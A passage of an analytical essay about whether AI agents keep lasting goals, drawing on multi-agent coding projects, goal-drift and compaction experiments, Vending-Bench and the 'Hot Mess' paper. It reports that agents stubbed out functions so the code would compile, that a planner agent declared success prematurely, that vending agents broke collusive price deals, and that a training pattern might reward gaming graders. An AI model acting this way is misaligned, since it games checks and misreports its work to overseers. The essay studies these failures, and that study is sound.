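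Tenenbaum does allow for one aim that covers a whole life: happiness, by which he means pursuing all one's ends well. This aim doesn't determine how much singing to give up for a faster marathon, so his view differs from Claim C, though the two may sound alike. People do rank some of their ends, but usually only a few at a time. For example, a father leaves a football match to comfort his child because he has decided that the child comes first.

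### When to abandon a plan

The writer is halfway through her history of bridges when her father falls ill. She could keep writing or move home to look after him. A critic of planning theories can say that she now has to compare the two options, and that if she can make every such comparison, she already has the ranking her plans were supposed to replace.

Part of Bratman's reply is that she should seldom reopen the question, because reconsidering a decision takes effort and carries its own risks. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) builds this idea into a design for a planning program, which filters out options that conflict with its plans unless a quick check selects one for full consideration. Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* gives the example of a person who has booked a trip to New York to see a musical when a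 favourite artist announces a concert near home.

The check has to take less computation than full deliberation, or the program might as well reconsider everything all the time. It will therefore make some mistakes. Cariani would have the program reconsider whenever a conflicting option is valuable enough in some single respect that the program can assess with almost no computation. He rejects a check that compares how desirable the options are overall. The writer could work in the same way. She can know that a parent's serious illness is enough to make her reconsider and that a cheap cruise isn't, without weighing either against her book.

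This explains when she should reopen the question, but not how she should answer it. For people whose values don't settle the matter, Bratman discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must either stay with his mother or go to fight with the Free French, and who can't compare the two. If he decides to stay and later decides to go, each decision fits something he values, but he has less control over the course of his life than if he had kept to the first. Bratman thinks that people who plan also want to govern their own lives over time, and that this gives the young man some reason to keep to his decision to stay. Bratman accepts that other ends can outweigh it.

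Outweighing does involve a comparison, as the critic says, but the writer has to compare only this book with her father's care this year. She doesn't need a rate for trading pages against visits that holds for the rest of her life. If she can't compare the two at all, her earlier decision can settle which to choose.

Deciding case by case can still be wasteful, just as it was wasteful to trade at two rates in the hospital budget. If she gives up three months of writing this year to spare her father one month in a nursing home, and next year refuses to give up one month to spare him three, she could keep every plan she makes. But the opposite choices would have given her two more months to write and spared him two more months in the home.

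## Tasks divided among many AI agents

A team of AI agents can finish a long project even though each agent works on it for only minutes or hours and remembers nothing afterwards. If the project needs one objective, something other than an agent's memory has to preserve it between sessions, whereas a person who spends years writing a book remembers what it is for.

### A million moves without a mistake

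The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks on the first, ordered by size with the smallest on top. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks this takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. In 2025, leading language models that tried to write out all the moves usually succeeded with five or six disks and failed with more.

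Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, describe a system called MAKER that solved the 20-disk puzzle perfectly. It makes a separate call to a language model for each move. The prompt contains the rules of the puzzle, the previous move, the position of every disk and a two-part strategy:

- If the previous move didn't move the smallest disk, move that disk one peg to the right, or from the third peg back to the first.
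- If it did, make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

The model outputs the next move and the resulting positions, and a program copies both into the prompt for the next call. No call has any record of what came before except the previous move.

A model that went wrong once in 100 moves would make about 10,000 mistakes over the whole puzzle, so MAKER holds a vote on each move. It asks the same question again and again until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. Suppose each vote is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes go to the same answer, which is the worst case. Take any series of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead, and swap the right votes with the wrong ones. The new series ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead, and its probability is ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ times that of the original, however long the series is. The right answer therefore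 wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

The chance of a perfect run is this number raised to the power of 1,048,575. The results below assume that each vote has a 1% chance of being wrong.

| Lead needed (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Wrong moves expected in the whole run | Chance of a perfect run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | practically 0 |
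| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

Each vote added to the required lead makes a wrong move about 99 times rarer, so even a much longer puzzle would need only a slightly larger lead. But the steps have to be small. A call that made 1,000 moves at this error rate would get them all right about once in 23,000 attempts, so the right answer would hardly ever get a second vote.

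The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, but some positions were much harder for the model than others, for no obvious reason. MAKER therefore discards any answer that is in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (words or parts of words). The error rate rose from around one in 1,000 to around one in ten in answers longer than about 700 tokens. In one long answer, the model tried to move a disk that had a smaller one on top of it, found three legal moves where the strategy should have left only one, and repeated itself until it ran out of space. One move in the full run still took 18 votes, and in some of the wrong answers the model had read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end.

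Meyerson and colleagues ran the puzzle on gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before it answers. They had estimated the cost of using each of several models from its price and the number of votes its error rate would require. They estimated that gpt-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they tried. With *k* set to 3, each move took at least three calls, so the whole run took more than three million calls.

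The researchers supplied the strategy that brought the stack to the third peg, along with the definition of a step. The prompt also names the third peg as the goal, but the strategy never refers to it. With 19 disks, the same two rules would build the stack on the second peg, even if every call followed them perfectly. So MAKER has the task-level coherence of Claim A, but the aim lies in the researchers' choice of rules that suit an even number of disks.

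The puzzle is also much easier to divide than most long tasks. No move uses up anything that another move needs, nothing unexpected happens, and no part of the job has to go worse so that another can go better. If a wrong move won its vote, the next call would start from the wrong positions, because the system never compares the stack with its correct state. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a strategy from having the insight to find one, and they mostly leave the insight to future work. In a preliminary experiment, agents also voted on how to break up multiplication problems, and they solved all the five-digit problems and about 95% of the six-digit ones.

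### A compiler with nobody in charge

Writing a large computer program involves the scarce resources, surprises and competing subgoals that the puzzle lacks. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), the Anthropic researcher Carlini described how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The compiler was 100,000 lines long and could build the core of the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor. Chris Lattner, who has designed several well-known compilers and languages, reviewed the code and said it looks like a "competent textbook implementation", as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

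No agent directed the others. A loop started each session with the same prompt and no memory of earlier sessions. The agent read its predecessors' notes, chose what looked like the next problem and claimed it by adding a text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same problem, the version control system (software that stores the shared code and combines everyone's changes) made the second one choose again. When an agent finished, it added its changes to the shared code and deleted its text file. If all 16 agents ran day and night, the average session lasted less than three hours.

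The prompt, the notes and, above all, the tests carried the goal from session to session. Carlini spent most of his effort on the agents' environment, and warned that Claude would solve the wrong problem unless the tests were nearly perfect. For much of the project, each agent could pick a different failing test and work on it.

Late in the project, new features often broke old ones. An agent working on one task had little reason to protect the results of another. Carlini added an automatic check to stop new changes from breaking code that already worked. Because the check set a threshold, no agent had to decide how many old features a new one was worth.

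A different problem arose when the agents tried to compile Linux, which is one big job rather than hundreds of small ones. All 16 found the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then had GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the Linux files, chosen at random, and gave only the rest to Claude's compiler. The agents could then trace a failure to a small group of files and go back to working on different bugs.

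The compiler is weakest on requirements that went beyond passing the tests. The code it produces runs more slowly than code from GCC with all optimisations turned off, although Carlini had assigned an agent to work on efficiency. On some processors, one early stage of starting Linux has to fit into 32 kilobytes. Claude's version took up more than 60, so the compiler uses GCC for that stage, which Carlini calls cheating.

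### Planners, workers and too many SQL packages

Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, also started with agents of equal rank. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that the agents claimed tasks in one shared file and had to wait for each other to release it, so 20 agents got about as much done as two or three. When Cursor removed the waiting, the agents made small, safe changes and none took on the hard problems. Carlini's agents may have done better because he gave each task its own file, and because a hard test keeps failing until an agent solves it.

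Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes several ways Cursor then tried to put an agent in charge. In one design, a single agent planned the work, started other agents, reviewed their code and decided when the job was finished. It stopped using other agents, did the work itself and declared success too early. In the final design, a root planner is responsible for everything the user asked for and writes no code. It can hand parts of the job to subplanners, which can divide them again. Like the driving subtask in MAXQ, each worker completes one task without information about the larger system. It then sends back a note with its results and any concerns.

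A swarm of this kind spent a week writing most of a web browser. Nobody had to intervene once it had started, but people rewrote the instructions between runs. When the instructions stressed implementing the official web standards, agents went deep into features that hardly anyone uses. Cursor had taken for granted that the browser should be reasonably fast, but the agents didn't balance speed against their other goals until the instructions included this requirement and time limits enforced it. Lin also blames the instructions for the first version's structure, which couldn't grow into a full browser.

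*Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin) describes another job, on which Cursor compared an older swarm with a redesigned one in July 2026. Both swarms had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, without access to the original code. Cursor graded the results on millions of database queries and never told the agents that this test existed. The agents therefore got their objective from the manual, and the test only measured how well they had followed it.

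In the old swarm, planners that had no information about each other sometimes built the same component in different ways. One run produced 54 packages of code, three of them for SQL, the database query language. Its agents made more than 70,000 conflicting changes before Cursor paused it in the second hour. In the redesigned swarm, planners had to make design decisions themselves and ensure that no two of their subplanners would settle the same question. They recorded their decisions in shared documents, and code that depended on a decision included a reference to it that the compiler could check. With the same model, the new swarm produced nine packages and had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours.

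Cursor ran this comparison with four combinations of models. After four hours, the new swarm passed between 73% and 85% of the test, and the old one between 11% and 77%. Each pair of runs used the same models, so the improvement came from how Cursor organised them. Cursor had also added new kinds of review and its own version control system, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the shared decisions.

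With Anthropic's Fable 5 as planner, both swarms eventually passed the whole test, but the old, badly coordinated one needed 64,305 lines of code for the core of the database, while the new one needed 9,908. As in the county's bridge project, the lack of a common standard led to waste but did not keep the project from finishing.

Runs with the new swarm cost between $1,339 and $10,565. In the cheapest, the planner was Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and the workers were Cursor's Composer 2.5, which is based on another company's model, Kimi K2.5, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*. Training had taught both the planner and the workers to follow instructions, but their shared aim of rebuilding SQLite came from the manual and the planner's instructions.

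### Opposed aims and crowded machines

Agents on one project can even have opposed aims. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how about 64 copies of Claude at a time translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, into the programming language Rust. The original was more than 535,000 lines long, and the job took 11 days. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for reasons why it was wrong, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, not the writer's reasoning. Sumner, Bun's creator, kept the roles separate because he thinks an agent that writes code is biased towards getting it accepted.

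Like the Cassini teams, the agents could disagree and still produce one result. Their common standard was a written guide to translating the code, together with Bun's existing tests. The tests contain about a million separate checks and work whichever language Bun is written in.

The subgoals on the way to passing those tests needed more care. When Sumner asked for code that would compile, agents replaced the functions that wouldn't compile with empty ones. This is like the robot that leaves a room by the nearest door because its subtask rewards only leaving. The empty functions would have failed the tests later, but Sumner noticed them before then and told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. He spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output for problems like this. When he found one, he had Claude change the process that produced it rather than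 the code itself.

The agents also had to share machines. About two minutes into the main translation, one agent set aside all the unsaved changes in the shared folder, another brought them back, and a third ran a command that erases them. A single slow search could freeze the disk for minutes. On Cursor's browser project, hundreds of agents compiled code at once and the disk became the bottleneck. An agent that started a slow job delayed all the others, but machine use had no price from which the agent could judge how much the delay mattered. Claim B predicts this kind of waste.

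Sumner banned slow commands during the translation and later set hard limits on memory and processor use. Nobody set a price for using these resources. Bans and limits are cruder than prices because they also rule out slow commands that would have been worth the wait, but they are easier to enforce. Anthropic avoided the problem on a later project by giving each agent its own machine.

When agents faced an unavoidable trade-off, a person often settled it for all of them. Carlini found that agents would spend hours running tests, so he gave them a quick option that runs a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Cursor at first required every change to the browser to be free of errors. One small mistake could then stop the whole project, as many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way. Cursor decided to accept a small, steady number of errors and suggests fixing them before a release. Each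 choice set a rate for trading correctness against speed on one project, as the finance department's $25,000 a day set a rate for the bridge.

### A theorem and a thousand agents

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. The agents needed less direction than the others described in this section. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and otherwise only commented on priorities now and then or offered encouragement. The proof took 11 days and uses 29,511 smaller theorems.

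The agents dealt with many surprises by themselves. On the third day, one of them pointed out a mistake that invalidated another's planned proof. On the fourth, an agent checked a result that a colleague had expected to take days and found that it depended on a theorem that the project's estimates put at months of work. Agents also usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and caught several false ones early.

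Earlier attempts at the proof failed because agents lost track of the state of the project. The successful team used a shared graph that linked each statement to the smaller ones it depended on, so any agent could look up what was still unproved. In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reported that 1,000 agents had reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without this graph or a researcher to steer them. One agent led the other 999, and they recorded their tasks and notes in an ordinary database. The software sent the leader 19 reminders of the time remaining, each with encouragement to keep going.

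This second team started with a good part of the plan: 59 intermediate statements to prove on the way to the theorem, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, and 47 results from the first proof. Its goal was also unusually easy to pass on, because the theorem fits on one line and a computer can check a proof of it, while no such check exists for whether a browser is pleasant to use.

Anthropic and Cursor wrote these accounts and sell the tools involved, though they are frank about what went wrong. The projects were also far from typical at the time. The Decoder cites a late-2025 study that found 68% of AI agents in everyday use took at most ten steps before a person stepped in.

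### Who keeps the record right

One could conclude from these projects both that a long task needs no lasting objective in any of its parts and that the projects succeeded because a plan, a set of tests or a person supplied the objective. No agent had to pursue the goal of building the compiler for the full two weeks, but the work went wrong wherever the agents lacked an adequate common record. This supports Claim A, as long as the whole arrangement of agents, records and people can count as what steers the project.

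An objective kept in a written record is easy to change. Cursor's swarm would have built a different database if it had been given that database's manual. Meyerson and colleagues add that agents with tiny tasks are easier to audit and have less opportunity to work together to cause harm. This applies well to an agent that sees one move of a puzzle, but less well to Cursor's root planner, which is responsible for the whole project.

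A defender of the persistence argument can reply that somebody still has to notice when the record is wrong. People did this on the compiler, the browser and Bun. They saw agents doing what a test or an instruction required while missing its purpose, and they could correct the record because they cared about that purpose. The root planner had the browser instructions but didn't replace them with better ones. Lin writes that agents follow their instructions to the end, whether those instructions are good or bad.

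This reply seems right about open-ended projects. An AI system that took over Sumner's role would have to check the work against Bun's purpose, as would a robot that has to invent its own subtasks. The Fermat teams needed to do this less because passing the checker meant proving the theorem.

Even that system would need Bun's purpose only while it worked on Bun. An early version of Fable 5 did much of the translation in May. Fable 5 later planned one of Cursor's databases, with separate instructions and tests. We can't tell from the two programs whether the model also had a goal of its own in both jobs, such as getting its work accepted.

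## Whether AI agents keep one goal through a long task

Sumner spent most of 11 days reading his agents' output, and stepped in when they lost track of the work's purpose. An agent that works alone has nobody to do this. Researchers have tested how well such agents keep to a goal by assigning them one and then giving them reasons to do something else. They call a gradual departure from the assigned goal *goal drift*.

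### A fund manager under pressure

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before anything else, set the agent's goal as either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The profitable stocks had high emissions, so the agent couldn't do both. Each quarter it received money to invest, along with emails from unhappy stakeholders and news of more successful rivals, but none of these messages ordered it to change its goal.

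The drift score is the share of money the agent put into the right stocks without pressure, minus the share it put into them under pressure. If the shares are 80% and 60%, the score is 0.2.

All four models drifted from the goal they were given. After 30 quarters, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when a plain prompt set profit as the goal, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it set low emissions. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest from profit, with scores above 0.9. Drift almost disappeared when the researchers added to the prompt that profit was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore emissions completely.

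The agents don't seem to have forgotten their goal. A human manager told to maximise profits, who then heard from the fund's backers about polluted groundwater, might reasonably wonder whether the instruction still stood. The researchers also found that messages appealing to the agent's helpfulness or honesty worked better than blunt demands for a change. Some of the agents may have been trying to help the people who wrote to them, which the score would count as drift.

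A harder test gave the agent a subgoal that served a larger goal, as in an ordinary long task. The agent had to make profits until the fund reached a certain size, then go back to cutting emissions. The longer it had spent on profits, the more it drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never put new money into the wrong stocks in 240 runs, but when it was under pressure after 64 quarters of making profits, it kept most of the polluting stocks it should have sold. All the models were worse at selling the wrong stocks than at buying the right ones.

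The length of the record did not explain much of the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the quarters spent on profits with one repeated word, keeping the length the same, most drift scores were much lower. When they replaced the agent's own earlier replies with nonsense, drift rose with the number of nonsense replies, which suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier actions. When they cleared the record but left the stocks in place, time spent on profits no longer increased drift. The models that drifted most in the nonsense test also tended to drift most in the original one, but most of these correlations were not statistically significant, so the researchers call the evidence for copying only suggestive.

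### Taking over somebody else's mistakes

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o mini and newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They scored drift as the share of the fund in the wrong stocks plus half the share left in cash, so an agent that corrects itself can return to zero. When the goal was profit and the prompt was firm, only GPT-4o mini drifted noticeably over 30 quarters.

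The researchers then had each of the newer models manage GPT-4o mini's fund for ten more quarters, with access to the record of how it had gone wrong. Qwen3 and the version of Gemini that doesn't reason before answering continued in the wrong direction. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned the fund to the right goal. In a longer test that also included a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 did so. Most of the others invested new money correctly but failed to sell what the fund already held.

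Unclear instructions caused some of these failures. GPT-5-mini recovered reliably only when the prompt made clear that the budget included stocks the fund already owned.

In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 quarters, and then the researchers rewrote the system prompt to ask for low emissions without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, as Claude usually did when it reasoned first. Qwen3, and Claude without reasoning, kept pursuing profit. Their trades alone don't show that they were more committed to profit than the others, since Qwen3 had also followed GPT-4o mini's record away from profit in the other test. A habit of continuing what the record shows can produce both results.

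Menon and colleagues also built a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while critically ill patients died in the queue. They measured the share of patient pairs in the wrong order. Most of the newer models kept to the instruction, and they recovered from GPT-4o mini's mistakes better than they had in the fund. An agent that drifts in this setting puts sicker patients first. It could do so because it is only weakly committed to its assigned goal or because it has a lasting concern for the sick, and the score doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

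These experiments fit Claim A if the agent's record counts as part of what steers the task. An agent that kept copying a discarded subgoal failed at its task, and the agents that did well kept returning to the assigned goal. The results also count against one version of Claim C, that an agent carries the goal of one task into the next. The same models pursued profit in some runs and low emissions in others, largely as the prompt asked. They could still have had a more general objective in every run, such as following instructions.

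### What a summary leaves out

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the record of a long job outgrows the window, the software that runs the agent usually has a model summarise it, and the agent continues from the summary. Engineers call this compaction.

Clearing the record did no harm in the investment fund because the goal was in the system prompt, which stayed. An instruction given during the work may not stay. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents a workplace rule early in a job, such as never to email anyone outside the company, and later asked them to do something that would break it. None of the seven models broke a rule when they could see the full record. After one compaction of the record, they broke the rules 30% of the time on average, and two of them did so 59% of the time.

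To check that the missing rule was the cause, Chen gave one model, GLM-5.1, a summary without the rule, and it broke the rule in 60% of runs. When the rule was restored to the same summary, it never did. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the one that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules 7% of the time when working from its own summaries and 53% of the time when working from a DeepSeek model's. Rules survived in 88% of summaries with a 300-word limit, but in only 23% with a 15-word limit. Compaction made no difference if the rule was in the system prompt.

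Compaction raised violations by only 6 percentage points for actions that the models tend to refuse anyway, such as deleting a live database, compared with 50 for ordinary company policies. A refusal learned in training is in the model's weights, so it carries over to every job, whereas a company's email policy exists only in the record. Models therefore have some standards that hold across tasks, as stated in Claim C, but a short list of refusals doesn't rank everything else an agent could do.

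The agents in Chen's tests kept to their task and sent the email they had been asked to send, but they lost a limit on how they should work. All their actions still served the task, which is all that Claim A requires, although an employer would also want them to follow the limit.

The losses grow when software summarises a summary. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) scattered 20 decisions through a simulated project conversation, including one to use Python 3.11 instead of 3.12 because the client hadn't upgraded. On average, 91% of the decisions survived one round of summarising, 62% two rounds and 46% three. Each time a decision was lost, the model's output went back to the usual choice, with no warning that anything was missing. Zahn and Chana were promoting another way to store such facts, and they chose decisions that a model would be unlikely to guess. Real projects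 contain many such decisions, though, because people don't need to write down what everyone would do anyway.

An agent can also keep its goal but lose track of the work it has done. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, stopped the agent partway through each, and replaced the record of its work with a summary about a tenth as long. The agent still had the original instruction, but it finished only 57% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of 12 models. It could take only as many further steps as the successful run had taken, so this limit may have caused some of the failures.

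The damage from a summary depended on where the agent's progress was stored. In searches for information, the progress was mostly in the record, and late summaries did the most harm. The agent finished 53% of searches after an early summary and 35% after a late one. In programming tasks, it finished 64% after an early summary and 86% after a late one, because the code it had written was still there. Even with no record or summary, it could finish 72% of programming tasks when it resumed three-quarters of the way through.

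Summaries can add things as well as drop them. *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, another 2026 paper on compaction, gives an example in which a user wants to send a friend the film titles the friend asked for. The summariser writes down "send the list" as the next step, and the agent then sends every title it has found. The agent can't tell that this step came from the summariser and not the user.

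One remedy is to keep commitments outside the record, as Carlini's agents did with their notes and tests. In Arjmandi's *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026), an agent that plays puzzle games consults a stored plan and never abandons it. When Arjmandi removed the store, the agent departed from the plan at every step, as expected, since it was not shown the plan and could have followed it only by chance. The test covered one game, and no version of the agent completed a level.

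### A year of selling snacks

In Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business. The agent must order stock, set prices and pay daily fees. A slide from an Andon Labs talk (AI Engineer, 2026) lists about 2,000 turns per run for the current version and 175 or fewer for the other tests it covers.

In the original version, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model fell into a loop in some runs and rarely got out of it. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) point out in their survey, *The Horizon Gap*, that these breakdowns had no clear connection with the context window filling up. So running out of room for the record doesn't seem to have caused them.

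The second version covers a full year and adds suppliers who try to cheat the agent. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports that the main score is an average over five runs. An agent that often lost track of its business would score badly, but so would one that kept its goal and bargained poorly. A high balance is therefore better evidence that an agent kept its goal than a low balance is that it lost it.

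In the latest results, three models ran competing vending machines on the same simulated San Francisco street and could email one another. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. A seller who cares only about money has a reason both to propose such a deal and to break it, so we can't tell whether an agent has changed its goal without knowing why it took each action.

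### Failures that differ every time

The vending agents did well in some runs and collapsed in others, although the job was the same. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this kind of variation to ask how AI systems fail. A model might fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal, or it might do things that serve no goal at all. The researchers gave models the same question at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance is how widely the results scatter around their average. Then

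error = bias² + variance,

error-incoherence = variance / error.

Suppose a coding agent tries ten times to fix the same bug, and a single automated test scores each attempt 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.

| Passes out of 10 | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
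| 9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

With one test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate p, because p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p. The agent that succeeds nine times in ten therefore has the highest error-incoherence in the table, and the agent that always fails has an error-incoherence of zero.

With more tests, the measure also reflects whether the same tests fail each time. An agent that passes each of two tests half the time has an error-incoherence of 0.5. An agent that always passes the first and always fails the second makes as many errors on average, but its error-incoherence is 0.

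Hägele and colleagues applied a version of this measure to multiple-choice questions from GPQA (advanced science) and MMLU (general knowledge). They also applied it to SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in real software, and to safety questions, such as whether a model would object to being disconnected. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025.

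In every setting, error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy MMLU questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed level or rose with size, and those results were very noisy.

The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that finds the minimum of a function step by step. When the models took their own steps, the larger ones ended closer to the minimum. Their bias fell faster than their variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

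Averaging several attempts reduced variance and left bias unchanged, as expected from the arithmetic. If each result in the table's last row were an average of nine independent attempts, variance would fall from 0.09 to 0.01 and error-incoherence from 0.9 to 0.5. MAKER's voting on the Towers of Hanoi works for a similar reason. But averaging can't correct an action that an agent has already taken and can't undo, such as sending an email.

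Hägele and colleagues predict from these results that failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a bad goal. In their example, an AI meant to run a nuclear power plant gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

### The critics and the revision

The most detailed criticism, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that the paper's conclusions rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of "incoherent". The paper's incoherence score is a ratio, which doesn't measure how often a model fails. A very capable model that hardly ever made mistakes would score as highly incoherent if those few mistakes were random, yet it could still pursue a goal very effectively. A broken model that always gave the same answer would score as coherent.

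The critic also thought the paper overstated its results on model size. In the Gemma 3 family, larger models' errors were less incoherent on four of five groups of questions. In the valley experiment, a small model that stops short of the lowest point may be biased because it can't do any better, rather than because it is aiming at another point.

Other readers questioned the finding about length. Models reason for longer on harder questions and make more mistakes there, so one reader thought it obvious that their errors would also vary more. This doesn't always follow, because a model that has learned a false fact will get a hard question wrong in the same way every time. Hägele and colleagues had also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, and found that the longer ones had more incoherent errors but were about equally accurate. Another critic replied that this still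 doesn't show that long reasoning makes a model erratic. On some questions, a short argument might plausibly support only one or two of the answers, while a long one could support any of them.

Hägele and colleagues accepted part of this. One of them replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name for what they measured, and that they hadn't studied how many errors models make or whether the errors within a single run are connected. The same researcher agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for superintelligent AI. In the revised blog post, the researchers refer to incoherence in errors throughout, describe the relationship with intelligence as inconsistent, and present the results as one piece of evidence about future failures. They kept the finding about length, which they consider their most robust. On hidden goals, they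 answered that a model that consistently worked towards some other outcome would show up in their measure as biased.

### One aim and many ways to miss it

That answer is right about a model that reveals its other goal on every attempt. But suppose a coding agent wants only to pass the tests and cheats whenever it notices a way to. It notices in some attempts and not in others, so its results vary and its error-incoherence is high, even though its motive is the same in every attempt.

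An agent with the goal its makers intended can produce the same pattern. It might fix a fault in nine attempts out of ten, reaching the result by a different route each time, which is Soares's test for wanting something, and misread a file name in the tenth. Its error-incoherence is 0.9 because of that one mistake, and the nine successes add nothing to the error. The valley experiment is an even clearer case, because every training example came from a program with one objective, yet most of the error in the larger models was still scatter.

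The paper's conclusion that inconsistent failures don't correspond to any stable goal goes beyond its measurements. The measurements show that long tasks give an agent many chances to go wrong at random, and that an agent needs a way to correct its mistakes as well as a goal. Claim A is about processes that complete their tasks, so failed attempts don't count against it.

Claim C is harder to test this way, because each measurement compares attempts at a single question, while the claim is about what a model pursues across different questions. Most of the questions also gave a model no way to advance a hidden goal, since no answer about chemistry would help it avoid retraining. The safety questions came closest to offering a way. Claude Sonnet 4 answered one of them, about being disconnected, differently in nearly every attempt. A model with a settled objective that included its own survival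 would probably have answered more consistently, unless it was hiding that objective. This is mild evidence against such an objective in one model from 2025, and what a model says about being disconnected may differ from what it would do in the middle of a task.

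## Whether training on many tasks gives a model one motive

A language model trains on many different tasks, and each one changes the same weights. Even if no single task requires a lasting objective, training on all of them might produce one. This is a separate argument for Claim C, and it depends more on how training works than on what a long task requires.

In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores the model's attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make whatever earned high scores more likely. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) describes what changes as cognitive patterns, which are computations inside an AI that influence its actions. Particular contexts can activate a pattern, as with shards in shard theory. For example, a robot might have a pattern that makes it grab any rubbish near the middle of its view. Patterns gain or lose influence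 through selection.

Suppose a model learns to write programs, answer medical questions and book flights. It may pick up a useful habit for each task, such as running a program before submitting it, asking what other medicines a patient takes, or checking dates twice. It may also sometimes work out what the grader will check and supply that. This last behavior can earn a high score on all three tasks.

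We can count how often training reinforces each pattern. Let there be *N* attempts in all, divided equally among *K* kinds of task. On its own kind of task, the model uses a local habit in a share *a* of attempts. On every kind of task, it uses the general pattern in a share *g*. If each use earns a high score, training reinforces each local habit aN/K times and the general pattern gN times, so the general pattern is ahead when

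K > a / g.

The table assumes a million attempts, with *a* at 10% and *g* at 0.1%.

| Kinds of task | Reinforcements for each local habit | Reinforcements for the general pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |

The general pattern gets the same amount of practice in every row, while each local habit gets less and less because the number of attempts is fixed. This is why the general pattern pulls ahead. In real training its lead would probably grow, since reinforcing a pattern also makes it turn up more often.

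The fixed budget also matters because many training methods reinforce an attempt only if it does better than the model's other attempts at the same task. With enough practice, a local habit could earn full marks every time, and then thinking about the grader would not improve the score. Varied training on a fixed budget leaves many local habits half-learned, so thinking about the grader can still help.

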